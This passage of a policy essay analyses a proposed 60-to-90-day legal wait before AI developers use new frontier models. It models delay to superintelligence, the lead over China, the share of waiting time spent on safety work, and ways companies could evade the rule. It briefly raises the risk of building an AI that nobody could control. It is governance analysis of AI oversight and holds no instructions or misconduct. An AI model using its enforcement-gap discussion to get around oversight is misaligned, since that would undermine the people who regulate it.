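Without the plan, Congress would probably not pass a similar law soon. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described "political intransigence" in Washington. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

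But developers would not carry on exactly as before. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would therefore add only 46 to 76 days at Anthropic. It would add the full period at a competitor with no wait of its own, unless the companies agreed on one privately. The legislators behind three state safety laws urged them to do so in a September statement (New York State Assembly, 2026).

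Anthropic also postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low, but the gap between six weeks and a few days is a good reason to estimate a policy's effect separately from its headline number.

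### Precedents for a compulsory wait

American merger law is the closest successful precedent. Since the late 1970s, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information. In 2001 Congress exempted many deals by raising the size at which the rule applies. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) found that officials almost stopped challenging the newly exempt mergers and that more of those mergers were between competitors. The rule had evidently been discouraging harmful deals as well as helping officials catch them.

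Merger officials know what they are looking for, though, and have decades of cases to compare. There is no agreed test for whether a model is safe to use to develop its successor.

A less encouraging case is the American pause on funding for experiments that could make influenza and some coronaviruses more dangerous. It lasted from October 2014 until December 2017, when a review process replaced it. The pause covered only federally funded research, so private and foreign laboratories could continue. A voluntary pause did worse when thousands of people signed an open letter in March 2023 asking developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and no leading company did. That failure supports Amodei's preference for a law, though three hand-picked cases aren't enough to estimate a law's chance of success.

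### How companies and officials could respond

The wait would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could improve its models in many small steps and call none of them significant. An early sign would be that the developer makes new internal versions more often, with smaller gains in each. Legislators could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the last model that was subject to the wait, so that small gains add up.

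A developer could also declare a model finished and keep training it while the clock runs. Evaluators inside the company could catch this by checking when the weights last changed.

There is another gap if a company sells access to its new model during the wait, because other developers could use it for AI research. It therefore matters how the proposal treats outside use. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes rules that cover only internal use from "uniform" rules that cover both internal and outside use. Unusually heavy use by other AI developers just after a release would be a sign that research was moving to them.

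To enforce the wait, an auditor has to know which model did which work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, including the model involved. They accept that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, and estimate that stronger measures could limit the error to about 6%.

Officials could misuse the power to extend the wait by delaying one company for so long that it could no longer compete. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process, which the June 2026 order against Anthropic lacked. If officials extended the wait for a single company without publishing a finding, that would be an early sign that they were using the power for another purpose.

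### What 60 to 90 days amounts to

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon". Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the method. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimate the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days:

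60 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.55 of a doubling

90 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.8 of a doubling

The best public models can handle tasks that take up to 27 hours. On this trend, they would reach 39 hours after 60 days and 48 hours after 90, so one wait of either length would prevent roughly that much progress if all research stopped.

Research wouldn't stop, because the developer could still use its previous model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did:

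time lost in each wait = length of wait × (1 − 1/*s*)

Suppose that each new model speeds up research by half, so that *s* is 1.5. A 60-day wait then delays research by 20 days, and six generations of models would add up to a delay of 120 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found nearly the same delay to superintelligence with a far more detailed simulation. The match is a coincidence, since the speedup and the number of generations here are invented, but the mechanism is the same.

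| Source | 14-day wait | Longer wait | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gould and Bostock | 37 days | 126 days (60-day wait) | Superintelligence |
| Lifland | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) | AI fully automates AI research |
| Lifland | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) | AI can do nearly all office jobs |

These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement adds little confidence. Lifland's estimates also assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

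In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) used simpler arithmetic to argue that Anthropic's 14-day wait is hopelessly short. Six generations would gain only 84 days even if all progress stopped during each wait. In the simulations, a wait of 60 to 90 days would gain about a third of a year, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei argued for in September.

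### If progress inside laboratories differs

METR's trend describes public models, which companies finish before releasing them. If task length is doubling every 1.8 months inside the laboratories, a wait of 60 to 90 days covers 1.1 to 1.6 doublings, compared with only 0.3 to 0.4 if it is doubling every 7.2 months. A faster private trend makes each wait more valuable, but it also increases what a developer can gain by cheating.

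Longer tasks don't necessarily mean faster research either. Anthropic's engineers can ship eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. A 60-day wait delays research by 40 days if the new model triples its speed, but by only about five days if the model speeds it up by 10%, in which case the law achieves very little. Evaluators with access to a company's research records could measure the speedup, and it may be the most useful number they could publish.

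Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level are even less certain. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's model and changed how quickly AI learns to recognise which research results will matter in real use. That change moved the date at which AI surpasses top experts in most fields from June 2027 to February 2029. This 20-month shift is about five times the delay from the proposed wait. An advocate should therefore be more confident that the wait would cause some delay than that the delay would come in the years that matter.

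### If only American developers wait

On 3 December, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed public model in general ability. A single 60-day wait would be shorter than that gap, and a 90-day wait would take up nearly all of it. Several waits together could exceed it, since the total delay in the simulations was around four months. The gap in hacking is six to seven months, so some of it would remain.

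The comparison probably overstates the danger. Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, and might also steal models or algorithms. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that China has less to copy if American models improve more slowly. Export controls may also widen the gap. But nobody has measured how much a pause in the United States would slow China.

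A company can't wait as long if its competitors don't wait too. Amodei says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a leader that waited 90 days could lose its position. That explains why Anthropic has committed to waiting only 14 days. Häggström, however, thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

### A range that includes harm

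The forecast can now combine the delay, the use of the time and the lost lead:

net benefit = delay × share used for safety − lead lost × value of a month's lead

Suppose that an advocate values a month's lead over China as much as half a month of safety work. Only the four-month delay comes from the simulations, and the other inputs are invented:

| What happens | Delay (months) | Share used for safety | Lead lost (months) | Net benefit (months of safety work) |
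|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers wait too | 4 | 75% | 0 | +3 |
| Only Americans wait, and China slows half as much | 4 | 75% | 2 | +2 |
| Only Americans wait, and China doesn't slow | 4 | 75% | 4 | +1 |
| The same, but new models hardly speed up research | 1 | 75% | 1 | +0.25 |
| Only Americans wait, China doesn't slow, and companies do little safety work | 4 | 10% | 4 | −1.6 |

The estimates range from a gain of three months to a loss of 1.6 months, before discounting for the chance that the forecast has the wrong sign. If China doesn't slow, the wait breaks even when developers use half of the time for safety work. If China slows half as much as the United States, they need to use only a quarter. For someone who thinks a month's lead is worth a full month of safety work, developers would need to use all of the time if China doesn't slow. For an advocate who gives the lead no value,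 the wait either helps or has no effect in this calculation.

The verdict therefore depends mostly on what companies do while they wait, which the wait doesn't control. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety research reduces it to 51% without delaying any capability. Also cutting capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point, even under the best such rule tested. The result depends on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, but it suggests that the law should also require a minimum amount of computing power for safety.

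Larsen and Dean (2026) propose an alternative to the plan in a blog version of their computing-log proposal. Companies could use at most 15% of their computing power for capability research, which they estimate would cause a one-year delay. If the wait gains four months and the cap gains 12, rejecting the wait to hold out for the cap makes sense only if doing so has more than a one-in-three chance of securing the cap. This threshold is approximate because the two delays refer to slightly different milestones. Legislators could also adopt both, which elifland and romeo would prefer if politics allowed it.

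### Limiting the cost of a mistake

A waiting period is easy to repeal. A developer could start using its newest model the next day, without anyone having to rebuild a factory or recall published weights. A lead lost during the wait would be harder to recover, and a blocking power created with the waiting period could outlast it. Having no waiting period could also have irreversible effects, if a poorly studied model helped build one that nobody could control.

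A sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, limits how long a mistaken rule can do harm, but it doesn't guarantee a serious review. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Companies can also use the expiry date to work out how long to stockpile experiments. For the pacing plan, it would make sense to let the wait expire but keep the reporting duties, so that legislators still get new evidence while they decide.

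The review has to come soon. At the pace METR reports, the length of task that AI can handle grows about threefold in six months and about tenfold in a year, so after a year the models would be very different from those the rule was written for. But American agencies missed more than half of the legal deadlines that Congress set between 1995 and 2014. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, argues for using rewards to make deadlines work, whereas most earlier proposals relied on penalties. An automatic expiry is useful because it doesn't depend on an agency finishing its report on time.

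Before then, a pilot scheme could test whether researchers still find serious faults in a new model after day 30. Officials would assign waits of 30 or 90 days to new models at random, and evaluators would record the day on which researchers found each serious fault. Anthropic's 14-day experiment, by contrast, has no comparison group, and the company both runs and judges it. The pilot would include too few models to show whether the chance of catastrophe had fallen, but its results could give officials a good reason to choose one length over the other.

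Incident reports would add evidence that no one can plan to collect in a pilot program. They should include near misses, since the OpenAI break-in did not meet California's reporting threshold. Aviation offers a model, as NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly.

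Supporters and opponents should also publish forecasts before the vote. Suppose that a supporter gives an 80% chance, and a critic 30%, that developers will spend at least half of the waiting time on safety. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the distance between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If it happens:

supporter's score = (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

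critic's score = (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49

Lower is better, so the supporter did well. One question is weak evidence, but a dozen would start the record that advocates and critics now lack.

It would be reasonable to review this plan six months after the first wait begins. Supporters should be ready to drop or redesign the rule if less than a quarter of the time went to safety, or if evaluators can't name a fault that developers fixed because of it. If China's lag has fallen from 93 days to below 45, that would be a reason to shorten the wait, unless China agrees to one too. Critics who predict regulatory capture should be ready to withdraw that prediction if Anthropic's lead over its American competitors hasn't grown.

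### When the demand for evidence blocks the evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to holding new rules to a high standard of proof. Governor Newsom said in his veto of SB 1047 that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". But companies hold much of the evidence about AI risk and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. If legislators refuse to act until they have proof, they may reject rules that would have produced it. Casper and colleagues compare this demand for proof with a doctor's advice to Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They add that a clean record can mislead, since the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it broke apart.

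Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register models, report incidents or protect whistleblowers, and weak evidence is a reason to adopt these rules sooner. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues listed 15 process goals and found that the United States had fully met only one, creating a government AI institute.

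The objection succeeds against any assessment that treats missing evidence as a reason to say no. Missing evidence should widen the range of possible results instead, and simple arithmetic shows when it is worth collecting more. Suppose the wait is equally likely to gain three months of safety work or to lose 1.6:

adopt now = 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.7 months

find out first, then adopt only if it helps = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 months

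Finding out before adopting looks better, but only if the benefit is still there afterwards. If the delay loses more than about half of the three months, adopting now is better, and with AI improving this fast, that could easily happen. A law that starts the wait now, collects evidence from it and expires unless renewed avoids much of the dilemma.

Casper and colleagues underestimate the problems that process rules can cause. They call the downside of making developers register large models practically negligible, which is fair for registration, but NEPA is also a process rule, and lawsuits over the studies it requires have delayed solar and wind farms. Legislators who want evidence from AI companies should specify in the bill who can sue over an inadequate report and how quickly a court must rule.

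In Amodei's plan, the risk assessments and embedded evaluators are mostly process rules, while the wait is substantive because it forbids a use of the model. Congress could adopt the evaluators without settling the argument over a 60- or 90-day wait. The evaluators' records would show how much each new model speeds up research, and what developers are still learning about a model when Anthropic's own 14-day wait ends.
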